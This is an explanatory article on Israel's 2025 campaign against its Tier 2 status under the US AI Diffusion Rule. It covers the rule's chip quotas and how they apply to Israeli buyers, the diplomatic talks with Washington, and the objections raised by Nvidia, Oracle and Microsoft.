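# Israel's 2025 campaign against its Tier 2 status under the US AI Diffusion Rule

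## What did the AI Diffusion Rule do, and what did Tier 2 mean for Israel?

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export regulation, in January 2025, its last week in office. The rule set worldwide licence requirements for the most powerful AI chips. It gave 18 countries and territories nearly free access, kept an existing near-ban on China and other countries under US arms embargo, and put a quota on everyone else. Lawyers and journalists soon called the group under the quota Tier 2. It included Israel, a close US ally where several American firms design such chips. The Israeli government asked Washington for better treatment. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it would drop the rule.

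An AI chip is a processor, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), that performs very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers connect thousands of them to train AI models. The American company Nvidia sells more than 90% of the world's graphics processors, according to *How will US graphics chips restrictions affect Israel?*, published in the Israeli business daily Globes on 14 January 2025.

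The US began to restrict these chips in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, required licences for sales to China. BIS judged that military and intelligence services there would use the chips for weapons design and mass surveillance, and it was concerned about even small numbers reaching them. BIS's 2025 rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, was based on a different concern, about large numbers of chips going to any country. BIS argued that a big enough cluster could train a model that helps non-experts build chemical or biological weapons, and that Chinese companies were already buying chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls.

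### Israel before January 2025

US export regulations sort countries into lettered groups. The A groups include trusted partners and members of arms-control arrangements, and the D groups include countries of concern. A country can be in both, as Israel was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2008), an old edition of the country group table, already lists Israel in three of the four D columns of the time: D:2 (nuclear), D:3 (chemical and biological) and D:4 (missile technology). Israel also belonged to A:6, a short list of countries that get some of the favourable treatment given to the closest partners, which are in A:5.

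This double listing began to matter in October 2023, when BIS extended the chip licence requirement from China to all of groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. BIS exempted any country that was also in A:5 or A:6, so Israel, a D:4 country, avoided the requirement that applied to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates from then on. In *NOT Letting The Chips Fall Where They May* (2023), the law firm ArentFox Schiff identified Israel and Cyprus as the only two countries that benefited from the exemption.

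Before the AI Diffusion Rule, an ordinary Israeli company needed no licence for advanced chips, in any quantity. The main exception was for buyers with a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, who needed a licence wherever they were. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that this requirement outlived the rule. Tier 2 therefore worsened Israel's position, whereas its Gulf neighbours had already lost their licence-free access in 2023.

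### What the rule required

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and BIS published it in the Federal Register two days later. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, which was also the deadline for public comments. Some security requirements for data centres did not apply until 15 January 2026.

The rule first required a licence for chips going to any destination in the world. This covered sales from the US, re-exports from third countries and transfers within a country. It also applied to chips made abroad with US technology, including Nvidia's chips from Taiwan. The rule then relaxed the requirement depending on the destination.

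Besides the US, **Tier 1** consisted of twelve European countries (the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Spain, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland), Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Buyers there could get chips without a licence once they had certified that they would not pass them on or use them to train the most advanced models for outsiders. BIS said it chose places whose governments had measures against the diversion of advanced technology and which had an "ecosystem" of firms likely to use AI in line with US interests. The exemption also depended on where the owner had its headquarters, so an Israeli company could not avoid the quota by putting its servers in a Tier 1 country such as Germany.

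**Tier 3** consisted of Macau and the arms-embargoed countries in group D:5, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS kept its presumption of denial for them, so it would refuse a licence unless the applicant made an unusually good case.

**Tier 2** covered the rest of the world. The law firm Gibson Dunn pointed out in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) that this put Israel, Singapore and some NATO and EU members in the same tier as countries that US officials regard as smuggling risks.

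The rule also required a licence to export the weights (learned numerical parameters) of unpublished AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Licence applications for recipients based outside Tier 1 faced a presumption of denial. The rule did not restrict published "open-weight" models or the use of closed models over the internet.

### The numbers that applied to Israel

BIS counted chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 TPP. The regulation set the largest company quota at 5,064,000,000 TPP, which the White House fact sheet on the rule translated into 320,000 "advanced GPUs". That is 15,825 TPP per chip, close to the H100's figure, and Tom's Hardware's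 *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* accordingly gives the limits in H100s. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, performs about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 36,000 TPP.

| Limit | TPP | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country allocation, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 | 22,000 |
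| Country allocation, doubled | 1.58 billion | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| National validated end user, second quarter of 2025 | 949.5 million | 60,000 | 26,000 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 | 141,000 |

The country allocation, the figure that made headlines, was 790 million TPP for the whole period from 2025 to 2027. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), in the policy archive AGORA, reproduces the legal wording, which calls this the "permitted cumulative installed base". BIS would add up everything it had licensed to Israel since the start of 2025. It would presume approval up to 790 million TPP and apply a "policy of denial" beyond that. Chips that Israelis had bought before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke down or left the country freed up room.

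Israel could get up to double its allocation if its government gave Washington assurances about protecting the chips. The White House described these as arrangements to align a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy policy with those of the US. BIS's list of countries with such arrangements was empty when the rule came out. A company that needed more than the allocation could use its licence application to name the officials with whom Washington should open talks.

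Three kinds of purchase stayed outside the allocation altogether, and they matter a good deal for judging how tight the quota was.

The low-volume exception let each buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year without a licence. The buyer had to certify that it was within its limit, and the seller had to pass the certificate to BIS within 30 days. As the law firm Covington noted, the exception did not cover purchases through distributors, and the limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a group could not multiply its allowance by ordering through subsidiaries.

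National validated end users were data-centre owners that BIS had approved in advance for one particular country. Companies based in Tier 1 or Tier 2 could apply, so this was the route for a large Israeli firm. Each approved company got its own ceiling on computing power, which rose every quarter from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to 5.06 billion in 2027. BIS set the ceilings to keep these clusters about 12 months behind what it expected the most advanced models to need. Approved companies also had to meet a long list of security conditions, including a ban on windows in the server core.

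Universal validated end users had to have their headquarters in Tier 1, which in practice meant mainly the big American cloud companies. One approval let them build in most of the world. They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside Tier 1 and no more than 7% in any single country outside it, and the American companies had to keep at least half of their total in the US. The White House thought 7% would likely amount to "hundreds of thousands of chips". A single American cloud company could therefore have installed several times as many chips in Israel as the country's whole allocation allowed, and none of them would have counted against that allocation.

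A separate exception let chip makers get processors for developing or producing chips, but not for training AI models. It would have helped the Israeli design centres of Nvidia and Intel. The 50,000-chip limit therefore applied only to orders that came from buyers without approved status and were too large for the low-volume exception, so the total number of advanced chips in Israel could have exceeded it.

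### Three Israeli buyers

A start-up that orders 500 H100s needs no licence, because the order comes to 7.9 million TPP, less than a third of the yearly low-volume limit. The start-up signs the certificate and buys directly from a seller abroad. It cannot use this exception to buy the chips from an Israeli reseller. If all 500 travel in one shipment, the seller has to email BIS beforehand, because notice is required for shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, or about 200 H100s. An order of 500 B200s would come to 18 million TPP, which is still within the yearly limit.

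The Israel Innovation Authority was planning a public supercomputer with 1,000 GPUs for universities and industry, which Globes listed among the projects that the rule might affect. With H100s, the machine would total 15.8 million TPP, below the annual limit of 26.9 million, and would not need a licence. With B200s, it would total 36 million, so the authority would have to spread delivery over two calendar years or apply for a licence. BIS would review the application with a presumption of approval, and the licence would use less than 5% of Israel's allocation. The limit applies to the ultimate parent, and it is uncertain whether BIS would treat the Israeli state as the authority's parent. If it did, other state bodies would draw on the same 26.9 million.

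By contrast, a cloud company planning to buy 60,000 H100s would need 949.5 million TPP, a fifth more than the entire country allocation. Through ordinary licences it could get at most about 50,000 chips, which would leave nothing for other Israeli licence applicants until 2028. A doubled allocation would cover the whole order and leave 40,000 H100s for other applicants, but it depends on a deal between governments.

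The company's better route would be to become a national validated end user. The ceiling for the second quarter of 2025, when compliance was to begin, was 949.5 million TPP, so the order would just fit. If the company ordered 60,000 B200s instead, which total 2.16 billion TPP, it would have to wait until the second quarter of 2026 to install them all.

But approval was not automatic. BIS set itself a 30-day target for universal applications and none for national ones. The rule's text is inconsistent about whether Israel's government had to be involved. Under one passage, BIS might first seek assurances between the two governments, while under another, a company was eligible only if the governments had an arrangement. If the second is right, the company depended on Israeli diplomacy whichever route it chose. The conditions also barred ties to "military end users" without naming any countries.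 Read literally, this could have applied to an Israeli company that worked with Israel's army, although BIS may well have meant only other countries' armies. Even an approved company needed further permission to train a model above the 10^26 threshold in Israel.

### Errors in the press, and how many countries were in Tier 2

Early coverage in Israel made the rule look harsher than it was for small buyers, but Globes overstated the country's total allocation. It reported "an annual quota of 50,000 for three years", or 150,000 chips by the end of 2027, when the allocation was 50,000 for all three years together. The mistake is understandable because BIS's explanatory preamble describes a count of chips licensed "in a given calendar year", and only the binding text makes the count cumulative from 2025.

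Most Israeli companies and institutions would not have needed a licence, although the same article described them standing in a long line in Washington for one. Yair Geva, a lawyer at the Israeli firm Herzog Fox & Neeman, explained later in the article that most orders are for fewer than 1,700 chips, which needed no licence. BIS counted Blackwell chips by TPP alone, so a B200 used up as much of the quota as about 2.3 H100s. Globes had thought it unclear how the rule would treat these chips, given that one does the work of four H100s in training and thirty in running models. If those performance figures are right, a buyer who used the quota on newer chips would have got considerably more computing power than the headline number suggests.

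Reports of how many countries shared Tier 2 with Israel range from about 120 to about 170. Holland & Knight's *New Export Controls Could Affect Israeli AI Industry* (2025) puts Israel there "along with 150 others". BIS never published a list, because the rule defines Tier 2 only as every destination outside Tiers 1 and 3, so the total depends on which places are counted. The United Nations has 193 members, and subtracting the US, the 17 favoured places that are members (Taiwan is not) and the 23 embargoed countries on Covington's list leaves 152. Adding dependent territories, which export regulations often treat as separate destinations, raises the total, as does forgetting to subtract Tier 3. A figure near 120 is harder to reconstruct and probably began as an imprecise "more than 120".

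## Why was Israel in Tier 2, and how much harm did Israelis expect?

The Biden administration does not appear to have given a public reason for leaving Israel out of Tier 1. In the rule's preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security set two conditions for Tier 1, measures against diversion and a suitable "ecosystem", and listed the places that met both. It did not discuss the other places or say which condition each had failed.

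Orit Farkash-Hacohen, a former science minister, came closest to citing an official reason. She chaired the AI subcommittee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, which discussed the rule on 15 January 2025, two days after it came out. According to the official record, *פרוטוקול מס' 9 מישיבת ועדת משנה של ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2025), she told the meeting that the US administration had classed Israel as a country without a clear national security strategy for technology, but she gave no source. She also said Israel was in "Tier B" and partly in "Tier D". The AI Diffusion Rule had no such tiers, so she may have meant the older Country Groups, where Israel had several D listings.

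### The Trusted Technologies talks

According to Globes on 14 January, Israel was in Tier 2 because it had no laws to stop technology leaking to China and its government had let talks with Washington on the subject lapse. The talks, called Trusted Technologies, began when Farkash-Hacohen was science minister and Eyal Hulata headed the National Security Council, which advises the prime minister. The US and Israel would form a strategic technology forum, and in return Israel would consider ways to prevent leaks, which would require legislation, but the government then fell.

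A month later, Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* added that Washington had wanted such rules since 2021. In the second half of 2022, under Prime Minister Yair Lapid, the two countries had signed a memorandum on managing risks in research data, exports and investment. But Globes wrote only that "it is believed" that the missing laws put Israel in Tier 2.

Farkash-Hacohen told the Knesset subcommittee that when Biden visited in July 2022, he agreed to closer technological cooperation on condition that the two sides set up a working group in Washington. She had concluded from her own inquiries that the group more or less dissolved under the next government. If it had finished its work, she said, "maybe" Israel would be in a different tier. Yoav Zaks of the National Security Council contradicted her, saying that the group still existed, that it had been active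 until about the US election of November 2024, and that Israel was now trying to carry it over to the new administration.

She had started the project and his organisation was responsible for keeping it going, so neither was a neutral witness. However, neither claimed that the group had produced an agreement. The Economy Ministry also nearly conceded the legal gap when it told Globes it was developing "legislative tools that will meet current US standards".

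Others pointed to Israel's dealings with China. In Calcalist's *Israel’s defense AI ambitions caught in the crossfire of U.S. chip policy*, an unnamed source close to the defence establishment blamed the use of Chinese-built infrastructure. Ariel Sobelman, a researcher at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS) in Tel Aviv, told the newspaper that American concern about leaks to China was "great and real".

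In February Globes went further, and much less convincingly, by suggesting that Israel and the other Western countries in Tier 2 all lacked laws against leakage. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members that Washington left out of Tier 1, including Portugal, Poland, Austria and Greece. Portugal applies the same EU regulation on sensitive exports as Spain, which was in Tier 1, so a lack of laws cannot explain why the two were treated differently, though BIS may have seen differences in how well they enforced the regulation. Switzerland and Singapore, which were also in Tier 2, have export-control laws too. Washington may have worried more about chips passing through Singapore, a busy trading hub, than about its laws.

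The size of a country's economy does not explain the list either. Sobelman pointed out at the hearing that New Zealand was in Tier 1 with an economy half the size of Israel's, while Switzerland and India were in Tier 2. He suspected that Washington had noticed Israel slipping in international AI rankings and no longer saw Israel's AI industry as much of an asset. When another participant asked whether technological trust was the reason, he said it was one of several.

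Portugal's case does not rule out the leakage explanation for Israel. A country had to meet both of BIS's conditions, so Portugal could have failed on one and Israel on the other. The talks are well documented, as is their lack of a result. It is reasonable to infer that this kept Israel out of Tier 1, because the explanation matches the first condition and because Washington offered a larger allocation to governments that aligned their export controls with its own, but no American official is on record confirming it.

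### What different groups expected to lose

The most alarming forecasts came out on the same day as the rule. Unnamed "market sources" told Calcalist that every AI processor bound for Israel would need separate approval from a US regulator, which would delay research and data centre construction. Israeli companies could still rent computing power from clouds in Tier 1 countries, but they would compete for it with 150 other countries, some of them much richer. Calcalist's *Israel faces AI crisis under new US export regulations* concluded that the rule "could effectively wipe out AI activity in Israel".

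The premise was wrong because it ignored the low-volume exception. Ziv Katzir, who ran Israel's national AI programme, told the subcommittee that his team had at first feared the high-tech sector would come to a halt, but no longer thought so after studying the rule. He saw no threat to Israeli research and development for the next two or three years, and was more troubled that Israel had been put in the wrong group of countries.

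The effect on data centres is harder to judge. Globes expected the rule to make Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia less keen to build in Israel, and reported that government ministries feared Israeli founders would start their companies elsewhere. The 7% limit for any one Tier 2 country would not have kept the big American cloud companies out. But three countries at the full 7% would nearly use up the 25% that a company could place outside Tier 1, so Israel would have to compete for that share with places such as the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Singapore. Data centres in Spain, a Tier 1 country, would not count towards the 25%.

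So the fear was reasonable, although the people who raised it had no figures and named no cancelled project. Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary sent a vice-president to the Knesset hearing, but she did not speak. The worry about founders was also plausible, because the Tier 1 exemption depended on where a company had its headquarters. A founder who expected to need very large numbers of chips had a reason to register the company in the US or Britain.

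Elad Dvir, the head of the Defence Ministry's AI branch, told the subcommittee that the ministry was bringing forward purchases planned for 2026 and 2027 to buy before the rule took full effect. (Globes called him a colonel; other Israeli outlets called him a lieutenant colonel.) Calcalist's *Israel moves swiftly to acquire AI chips before Biden export limits* also quotes him as saying "We are gradually losing our security independence", but the Knesset record does not contain that sentence. When Farkash-Hacohen suggested to him that the rule was moving Israel away from technological independence in military matters, he answered "Correct" and added that the US already limited cooperation on space and quantum technology.

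Dvir's testimony was calmer than the headlines. He was more concerned about having to explain to Washington what his ministry did with its chips than about the 50,000-chip limit, which neither the ministry nor the country as a whole was close to reaching. He expected most of the restrictions to fall on the defence industry, and he did not know how the rule would affect commercial cloud centres in Israel that the ministry also used. Israel had recently joined an international declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Dvir conceded that this had not improved Israel's ranking, but he hoped it would help in talks.

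The concern about disclosure was justified for large orders, since licence applicants must tell BIS who will use the chips and for what. The more dramatic warnings had less support. A senior executive at a defence company told Calcalist that weapons systems might arrive late, and Sobelman said that strikes on terrorists might fail because computers carried out commands too slowly. Neither said how many chips the army or the industry needed, and Dvir's remarks on quantities count against their warnings.

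For many of the politicians and experts, the insult mattered as much as the limits on chips. Farkash-Hacohen reminded the hearing more than once that Yemen was in the same group. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant who briefed the subcommittee, contrasted Israel's access to American F-35 fighter jets with the new limits on processors, some of which Israeli engineers had helped to develop. Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver*, from February 2025, describes the immediate effect as "mostly on Israel's reputation", with possible harm to the tech industry later. That seems right, because companies did not have to comply until May. Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich also spoke of status when he welcomed a later change in US chip policy, saying it would "help maintain Israel's position as a key economic partner", according to Israel National News.

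### The chips Israel planned to buy

Nobody at the hearing knew how many advanced chips Israel had. Eliabayev said the country had never needed to count them, and the Innovation Ministry was only beginning to compare the rule with actual consumption. The figures mentioned there were small compared with the allocation of 790 million TPP.

| Project or estimate | Size | TPP | Share of allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
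| Public supercomputer (Globes) | 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 2% |
| Public supercomputer (Katzir) | 2,000 B200s | 72 million | 9% |
| Israel's use in one year (Katzir) | 5,000 to 6,250 H100s | 79 to 99 million | 10% to 12.5% |
| National computer proposed by Sobelman | 19,000 H100s | 304.6 million | 39% |

The chip types in the table are partly assumptions. Katzir expected the supercomputer to use about 2,000 processors from Nvidia's newer B series, and the table counts them as B200s. He said the supercomputer was far below the limit. This was true of the country allocation, but it would have exceeded the low-volume exception unless the state spread delivery over three calendar years.

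Katzir derived his estimate of Israel's yearly use from the allocation, which he put at eight to ten times that amount. Like Globes, he mistook 50,000 chips for a yearly limit, but his conclusion still mostly holds. Three years at the same rate would come to between 15,000 and 19,000 chips, well under half the allocation if they were all H100s. If they were all B200s, the allocation would be about 22,000 chips, and even constant demand would come close to it, except that orders under the low-volume limit did not count. Fast growth in large orders could have used up the rest before 2028.

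Even the national computer proposed by Sobelman, who was among the strongest critics of Israel's position, would have fit within Israel's allocation. He wanted a machine of 1,289 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second), which he estimated would cost about 4 billion shekels, almost fourteen times the budget of about 290 million for the existing supercomputer project. The subcommittee adopted his target, which by its own conversion would take up 39% of the allocation, leaving room for other large orders.

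An opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post by a lawyer who specialises in technology regulation also predicted limited damage, for two main reasons. The rule capped computing power, not the number of chips, so the piece was wrong to argue that the cap would matter less as each chip became more powerful. Its other argument was that Israel is too small for vast server farms and is better at designing chips than at housing them. This fits the projects under discussion in January 2025, though Globes named one private company, Sheinfeld Engineering, that was interested in building an AI server farm. Globes didn't say how many chips the farm would hold. A farm with tens of thousands of chips could have hit the cap unless its owner became a validated end user. The quota itself was a serious obstacle only for Israeli projects of this kind.

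Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* traced Israel's weakness in AI to its lack of a long-term plan. The Knesset had scheduled its hearing on Israel's decline in AI rankings before the rule came out, which supports this view. The venture capitalist Michael Eisenberg, whom Ynetnews quoted on the government's "ineptitude", had also recorded his remarks before then. The public supercomputer was already late, and Sobelman doubted that Israel could have obtained the best chips for it even without restrictions, because demand was so high.

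Money was also a problem. At a Knesset committee meeting on 17 February 2025, Science Minister Gila Gamliel compared Israel's budget of 1 billion shekels over five years with the $500 billion announced in the US and the more than €200 billion announced at a summit in France (Knesset, *פרוטוקול מס' 59 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה*, 2025).

Katzir wanted Israel to have a computer among the world's top 50 rather than try to match such spending. He thought reaching the top 10 would cost about ten times as much and do little for the thousands of smaller companies he hoped to help. The Israel Innovation Authority's *AI Strategy 2026* (2026) similarly argues that the US will continue to lead in large models and infrastructure, and that Israel should specialise in fields where size matters less.

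## How did Israel and Nvidia press Washington?

Companies did not have to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025, which gave its opponents four months to get it changed. On the day the rule came out, Globes' *Biden includes Israel in graphics processor export restrictions* suggested that "a special effort" with the incoming Trump administration could reverse the decision. The Israeli government and Nvidia both made such an effort, but Israel asked for better treatment for itself, while Nvidia wanted the US to abandon the rule for everyone.

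### Israel asks for an exemption

At the Knesset hearing on 15 January, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev urged the government to set up a dedicated team for talks with the Americans and to press the technology giants operating in Israel. According to the Knesset record, he thought Israel could reach Tier 1 if it found out what bothered Washington and fixed it.

By early February the issue had reached Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, who was about to visit Washington. Calcalist's *AI chip access is "a top priority" for Netanyahu* reported that Shmuel Abramson, the Finance Ministry's chief economist, called an exemption "a top priority" for Netanyahu and Finance Minister Bezalel Smotrich on the trip. The exemption had to compete with the war in Gaza, a hostage deal, relations with Saudi Arabia and the threat of new American tariffs.

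Netanyahu met President Donald Trump on 4 February, but they did not discuss chips, according to Globes. Netanyahu raised the issue on 7 February with Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary. Two sources told Axios that Netanyahu asked for a waiver to exempt Israel from the chip controls. An American source said that Lutnick discussed the request but made no promises. The Senate had not yet confirmed Lutnick, so he could not have granted a waiver at the time. A senior Trump administration official doubted that Israel would get one in the near term, telling Axios, "We can't start making exceptions right now", and citing national security.

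The Jerusalem Post, citing the Israeli news site Walla, also reported that Lutnick said he would examine the issue. The Post said the request was made in a meeting with Trump, which conflicts with the accounts in Axios and Globes. Its quotation from the senior official nearly matches the one in Axios, so the two reports probably share their sources and do not independently confirm each other.

Netanyahu was more optimistic. The following Monday he said of lifting the restrictions on Israel, "They plan doing it", according to Globes. No American official confirmed this, and Globes wrote that the administration was discouraging the idea. Netanyahu and the senior official could both have been right if Netanyahu had heard that the administration meant to rewrite the rule for all countries, since the official had ruled out only exceptions. But a rewrite might not have helped Israel. Later that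 month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Trump's officials were considering how to strengthen the restrictions while simplifying them.

Globes took the choice of Lutnick over Trump as a sign that the matter involved national security. But Lutnick may have been chosen simply because his Commerce Department had written the rule and would have to amend it. Globes also predicted that Washington would demand something in return for any relief, as it soon did, and might hold the relief back for a wider Middle East agreement.

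### What the two governments wanted from each other

Finance Ministry officials were already discussing the "required arrangements" with the US in February. Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon* (12 May 2025) gives the fullest account of the talks, though it relies largely on unnamed senior sources. It describes two American demands.

The first concerned exports. Israel's Economy and Defence Ministries each license the sale of sensitive products abroad, and Washington wanted them to expand their control lists to cover technology companies, so that fewer products could reach China. Globes wrote that the existing list covered only defence products and fintech services. That description looks too narrow, because Israel also controlled exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses. The disagreement was probably about how much civilian technology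 the lists should include.

Washington's second demand was that the Finance Ministry supervise foreign investment in civilian companies more closely and enforce its rules better, particularly for money from China. This went well beyond chips, and even an Israeli start-up that had never bought an H100 could have found it harder to accept a Chinese investor or sell to a Chinese customer.

In return, Israel wanted easier access to chips and a broader strategic partnership with the US on technology and national security. The two governments had discussed a similar bargain in the earlier Trusted Technologies talks, and it fitted the rule's offer of a doubled allocation. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) lists leverage for deals with individual countries as one of the rule's three priorities, along with control over advanced technology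 and promotion of American products.

The Trump administration wanted to keep that leverage. Lutnick said at a conference in March that he intended to include export controls in trade agreements. In late April, officials were considering replacing the tiers with agreements between governments, according to a Reuters report cited in Calcalist's *Trump considers AI chip policy shift that could loosen limits on Israel*.

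### Why the talks stalled

Globes' sources mostly blamed the Americans for the delay, saying Israel was ready to compromise and sign at once, outside the regular trade negotiations. One senior source said the US was preoccupied with China and "not very open to talks with Israel on the matter". Another pointed out that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, was now mainly responsible for both tariffs and chip restrictions. About a hundred other countries were seeking trade agreements that would also settle their chip imports, and Israel was not a high priority.

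Linking chips and tariffs was also awkward for Israel because its negotiators had to answer American complaints about China and trade at the same time. Israel was already asking Washington to spare it from new tariffs despite its growing trade surplus with the US, and Calcalist reported in February that Israel bought 52% more from China than from the US.

Israel's side of the talks was also poorly coordinated. The National Security Council used to handle these contacts. By May 2025, four months after Eliabayev had called for a dedicated team, the council, the Finance Ministry and the Economy Ministry were each approaching the Americans on their own initiative, "without an orderly interface", as Globes put it. Several people had already been involved before Netanyahu's February trip, when Calcalist listed those working on economic relations with Washington: Abramson, the Finance Ministry's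 representative in Washington, the Economy Ministry's attaché there and the prime minister's economic adviser.

It is hard to say which problem mattered more. The sources who blamed Washington were close to the talks and had a reason to protect Israel's reputation. Their claim that Israel was ready for an immediate agreement also deserves some caution, because the Economy Ministry had said in January that it was still developing the necessary legislation. But better organisation within the Israeli government would not have given Greer more time.

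Eitan Yudilevich led the BIRD Foundation, a US-Israeli fund for joint industrial research, for 17 years. In *Chaos in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policies* (2025), he argued that Israel was unlikely to fare better under a replacement rule unless it stopped delaying a national AI strategy and coordinated that strategy with the US.

### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had been lobbying against the rule since before its publication, according to Fortune (2025). On 13 January Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice-president of government affairs, published what Fortune called "an unusually blunt blog post".

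In Nvidia's statement, Finkle complained that the outgoing administration had drafted more than 200 pages of regulation in secret and without proper legislative review. He argued that the rule would control technology already found in gaming PCs and other consumer hardware, that it would do nothing for American security, and that by "attempting to rig market outcomes" it would weaken the competition that had kept the US ahead. He praised the first Trump administration twice and looked forward to "a return" to policies that strengthened American leadership, but did not mention Israel.

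The point about gaming PCs was relevant to which chips should need a licence, but it mattered little for quotas that started in the tens of thousands of H100s. The complaint about secrecy was fairer, because the rule took effect before the public could comment on it.

Nvidia had a newer argument by the end of April, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in Washington that any new version of the rule would have to recognise that "the world has changed fundamentally" since January. Combs's *White House considers lifting AI chip restrictions for the UAE*, published in The National, explains that he meant the progress of two Chinese companies, the AI developer DeepSeek and the chip maker Huawei. If China could supply good models and chips of its own, American limits would send customers to Chinese suppliers. Huang seemed to accept that there would be some replacement rule, a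 softer position than Finkle's in January.

### The case Nvidia had to answer

The rule's supporters worried about the same competitor. On 2 January 2025, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Republican and senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to the commerce secretary to support the coming framework. They wanted it to be stricter about companies that did business with entities tied to the party, according to the committee's *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Express Support and Call For Redlines* (2025).

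The AI company Anthropic made a longer case in a submission to BIS in April. It argued that America's lead in AI depended on more computing power than China had, and that the framework would protect this lead by denying China powerful AI infrastructure. It also proposed measures against smuggling. Anthropic buys chips rather than sells them, so it had much less to lose from export quotas than Nvidia.

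In the statement, Finkle denied that the rule would improve security but did not address smuggling or BIS's worry about large clusters abroad. Huang's argument was better, because a quota that pushed buyers towards Huawei would defeat its own purpose. But his argument depended on Chinese companies having enough good chips to export. Calcalist noted in February that Huawei and other Chinese firms had struggled to match Nvidia's best products, though analysts thought DeepSeek's cheap models might create an opening for them.

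Israel could hardly make this argument itself, because Washington was asking it to loosen its ties with China. A threat to buy Huawei chips would have confirmed the very suspicion Israel was trying to dispel.

### Nvidia's stake in Israel

Nvidia had a good deal to protect in Israel. It had bought the Israeli networking company Mellanox in 2020 for about $7 billion, and by 2025 it employed several thousand people in the country. It also had a private supercomputer there, which Ariel Sobelman told the Knesset subcommittee could run at 41.5 petaflops, enough for roughly 35th place in the world. The Jewish Press (2025) reported in January that Nvidia was investing half a billion dollars in an Israeli server farm.

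The rule threatened these operations less than it might seem. As an American company, Nvidia could have applied to become a universal validated end user, and the exception for chip development would have covered much of its engineers' work. Israeli customers who wanted to place very large orders faced a tighter limit, and Nvidia would have sold them somewhat less.

Nvidia had little commercial reason to use its influence to seek a waiver for Israel, because its worldwide sales mattered far more. It earned more abroad than in the US, and about 17% of its revenue came from China, where earlier controls already restricted what it could sell. The new rule added quotas in some 150 other countries, and a waiver for Israel would have left nearly all of them in place.

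Ending the rule would not necessarily have given Israel what it wanted. If agreements between governments replaced the tiers, Israel would still need an agreement. The changes under discussion in April included cutting the licence-free limit from about 1,700 H100s to 500. Israel's planned public supercomputer, with 1,000 H100s, would have exceeded the proposed limit but not the existing one. Even so, ending the rule and upgrading Israel's status were compatible aims, and an Israeli official told Axios in February that Israel hoped Trump would either change the framework or upgrade its status.

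### Oracle, Microsoft and Ted Cruz

Opposition to the rule was much wider than Globes suggested in February, when it wrote that "almost no voices" apart from Nvidia and Senator Ted Cruz had criticised it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president at the software and cloud company Oracle, attacked a draft on 5 January, before BIS published the rule. Glueck's *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (2025) predicted that it would be among the most destructive regulations "to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". In April he questioned the logic of putting Israel in the same tier as Yemen. Israeli politicians had made the same comparison in January, but Glueck used it to argue that the tiers made no sense. He also said nobody had briefed him on the administration's plans.

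Microsoft took a more moderate position. In a blog post on 27 February, *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, its president, Brad Smith, asked the administration to remove the quotas and stop putting allies in a second tier. He supported keeping the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how customers could use AI, and called for more resources for the Commerce Department to enforce them. According to Calcalist's *Microsoft urges Trump to ease AI chip restrictions on Israel and allies*, Microsoft also backed the full ban on Tier 3 countries and some of the licensing system for Tier 2.

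Smith's main complaint was that customers in Tier 2 countries could no longer be confident of buying enough computing power from Microsoft. The requirement that Microsoft keep half of its capacity in the US was less of a problem, since Smith said a "solid majority" would stay there anyway. He named Israel once, in a list of nine affected countries, and wrote more about Poland, where Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion. The headline of Globes' *Microsoft: Exempt Israel from AI-chip export restrictions* (2025) is misleading because Smith wanted the quotas lifted for all nine countries and others like them, and made no separate request for Israel.

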